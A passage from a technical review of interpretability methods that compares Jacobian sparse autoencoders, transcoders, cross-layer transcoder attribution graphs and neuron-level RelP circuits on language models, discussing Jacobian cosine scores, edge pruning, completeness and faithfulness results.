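But the two methods describe the same MLP, so one can at least compare how accurately they do so. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, use a score that would work for both. They treat the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's Jacobian as two long vectors and compute the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the matrices are proportional. For a JSAE pair, one could translate the Jacobian between latents back into the MLP's own coordinates,

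$$\tilde J=W_{y,\text{active}}^{\text{dec}}\,J^{\text{active}}\,W_{x,\text{active}}^{\text{enc}},$$

and compare $\tilde J$ with the MLP's Jacobian in the same way. Removing the smallest entries of $J^{\text{active}}$ would then show how accuracy falls as the graph gets sparser. JSAEs would have an advantage, since their Jacobian is computed from the MLP itself, but the numbers would still be meaningful.

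One could also compare edge counts by placing a transcoder between two ordinary autoencoders. With 32 active latents at each of the three stages, a token has up to 1,024 edges into the transcoder and 1,024 out of it. One could then remove edges until the model's loss rises by a fixed amount, and compare the number remaining with the JSAE's.

Methods with different training objectives can still be compared on a common score, as two papers have done for transcoders and ordinary SAEs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP output is by construction a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than that of an SAE trained on the MLP's output, and its directions were 52.6% more similar to the true ones on average. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two methods on an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. With the same number of active latents, transcoders matched the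 MLP's output about as well as SAEs or slightly better in all six settings. Neither comparison includes a JSAE or counts edges.

Which method performs better can depend on the metric. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons and applying a trained linear correction to the output. On Gemma 3 4B, transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output better, but the neurons with the correction preserved the model's predictions better.

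Their Jacobian results also give evidence about what dictionaries learn when training ignores derivatives. At layer 22 of the same model, the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. The latents that closely matched single neurons gave about the same cosine on their own, while the other latents gave only about 0.05. A dictionary can therefore predict a layer's output fairly well even if it responds differently from the layer to small changes in the input.

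A cosine of 0.3 may be better than it sounds, because a transcoder with $k$ active latents has a Jacobian of rank at most $k$ and can't exactly match a higher-rank one. If all the singular values of a $2{,}560\times2{,}560$ Jacobian were equal, even the best rank-64 approximation would have a cosine of $\sqrt{64/2560}=0.16$. Real singular values are uneven, so the true limit is higher, and reporting it would make the scores easier to interpret. But the limit doesn't explain the gap between neuron-like latents and the rest.

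### Linear edges in attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combines dictionaries trained without derivatives with edges computed from a Jacobian. The dictionaries are cross-layer transcoders. Each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later layers. The edges form an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the transcoder's errors and the possible output tokens.

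The transcoder already replaces the MLPs, so the remaining nonlinear steps between two latents are attention and normalization. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and the normalization divisors at their values for the prompt, much as Golden does for the detached Jacobian. They also treat the original MLP outputs as constants, because the latents account for them. The path from one latent to another is then linear. If latent $s$ has activation $a_s$ and writes in direction $d_{s,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, and latent $t$ has encoder direction $e_t$, the edge is

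$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_\ell e_t^{\top}J_\ell^{\text{frozen}}d_{s,\ell}.$$

For example, suppose a latent with activation 2 writes at only one layer and reaches the next latent only through the skip connection. If $e_t^{\top}d_s=0.8$ and the normalization step divides by 4, the edge is $2\times0.8/4=0.4$. The edges into a latent add up to its input before the activation function, apart from any bias, so no integration path is needed. Adding error terms makes the whole graph reproduce the model's output exactly on that prompt.

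Before pruning, these graphs can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. This lowers the graphs' completeness score by about 20%. The score measures how much of the influence comes from latents in the graph instead of from errors or deleted nodes. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a milder setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

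Pruning for a single prompt is much easier than finding edges for ordinary text in general, the task Bushnaq and colleagues set for LIB. When Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold across prompts, they found many strong weights between latents that are never active together. These weights have no effect in practice, but they make the general graph hard to understand. Weighting each connection by how often its latents are active together removed many of them, but it also made the graph depend heavily on those statistics.

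The edges predict effects in the real model reasonably well. Across pairs of latents, the graph's estimate of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier latent. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew in later layers.

A more basic limitation of freezing attention is that the graph doesn't show why the model attends to a particular word. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider the graphs essentially useless for some prompts. An ordinary Jacobian would at least include how small changes affect the attention weights, though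 its edges would no longer add up so neatly.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues do not use learned dictionaries. They used RelP to find their circuit of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, which is about as small as the SAE circuits. RelP freezes attention weights, normalization divisors and part of the activation function, then multiplies each neuron's activation by the resulting gradient.

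Llama's gated MLPs still multiply two input-dependent numbers after this freezing, so the attributions would add up to twice the output, as in the earlier product example. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient at each such product. For a simple product, this gives the same result as integrated gradients but takes only one backward pass.

Individual neurons can also be informative. For a question that requires the model to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases.

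But the comparison with SAEs counts only units, because Arora and colleagues tested edges only between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges with RelP to exceed 80% faithfulness, where a circuit at 100% fully reproduces the model's preference for the right verb. That is a lot of edges for such a simple task, and without a matching count for SAE latents, it doesn't show that neurons have sparser connections than latents do. They also acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

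Ameisen and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons. However, their baseline set all neurons below a fixed activation threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that a fairer test would have applied the same gradient-based tracing to the neurons without a threshold.

Shabalin and Piotrowski offer a partial explanation for why the two kinds of circuit can look so similar. In 13 publicly available transcoders, many of the latents most active in later layers were close copies of single neurons. They also trained pairs of transcoders on Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. The largest had a million latents, but only about 22,000 of them reappeared in the second training run. That is close to the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

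Neurons still don't represent some specific concepts that a larger dictionary does. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best transcoder latent and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then checked the text that activated each one most strongly. The latent responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none.
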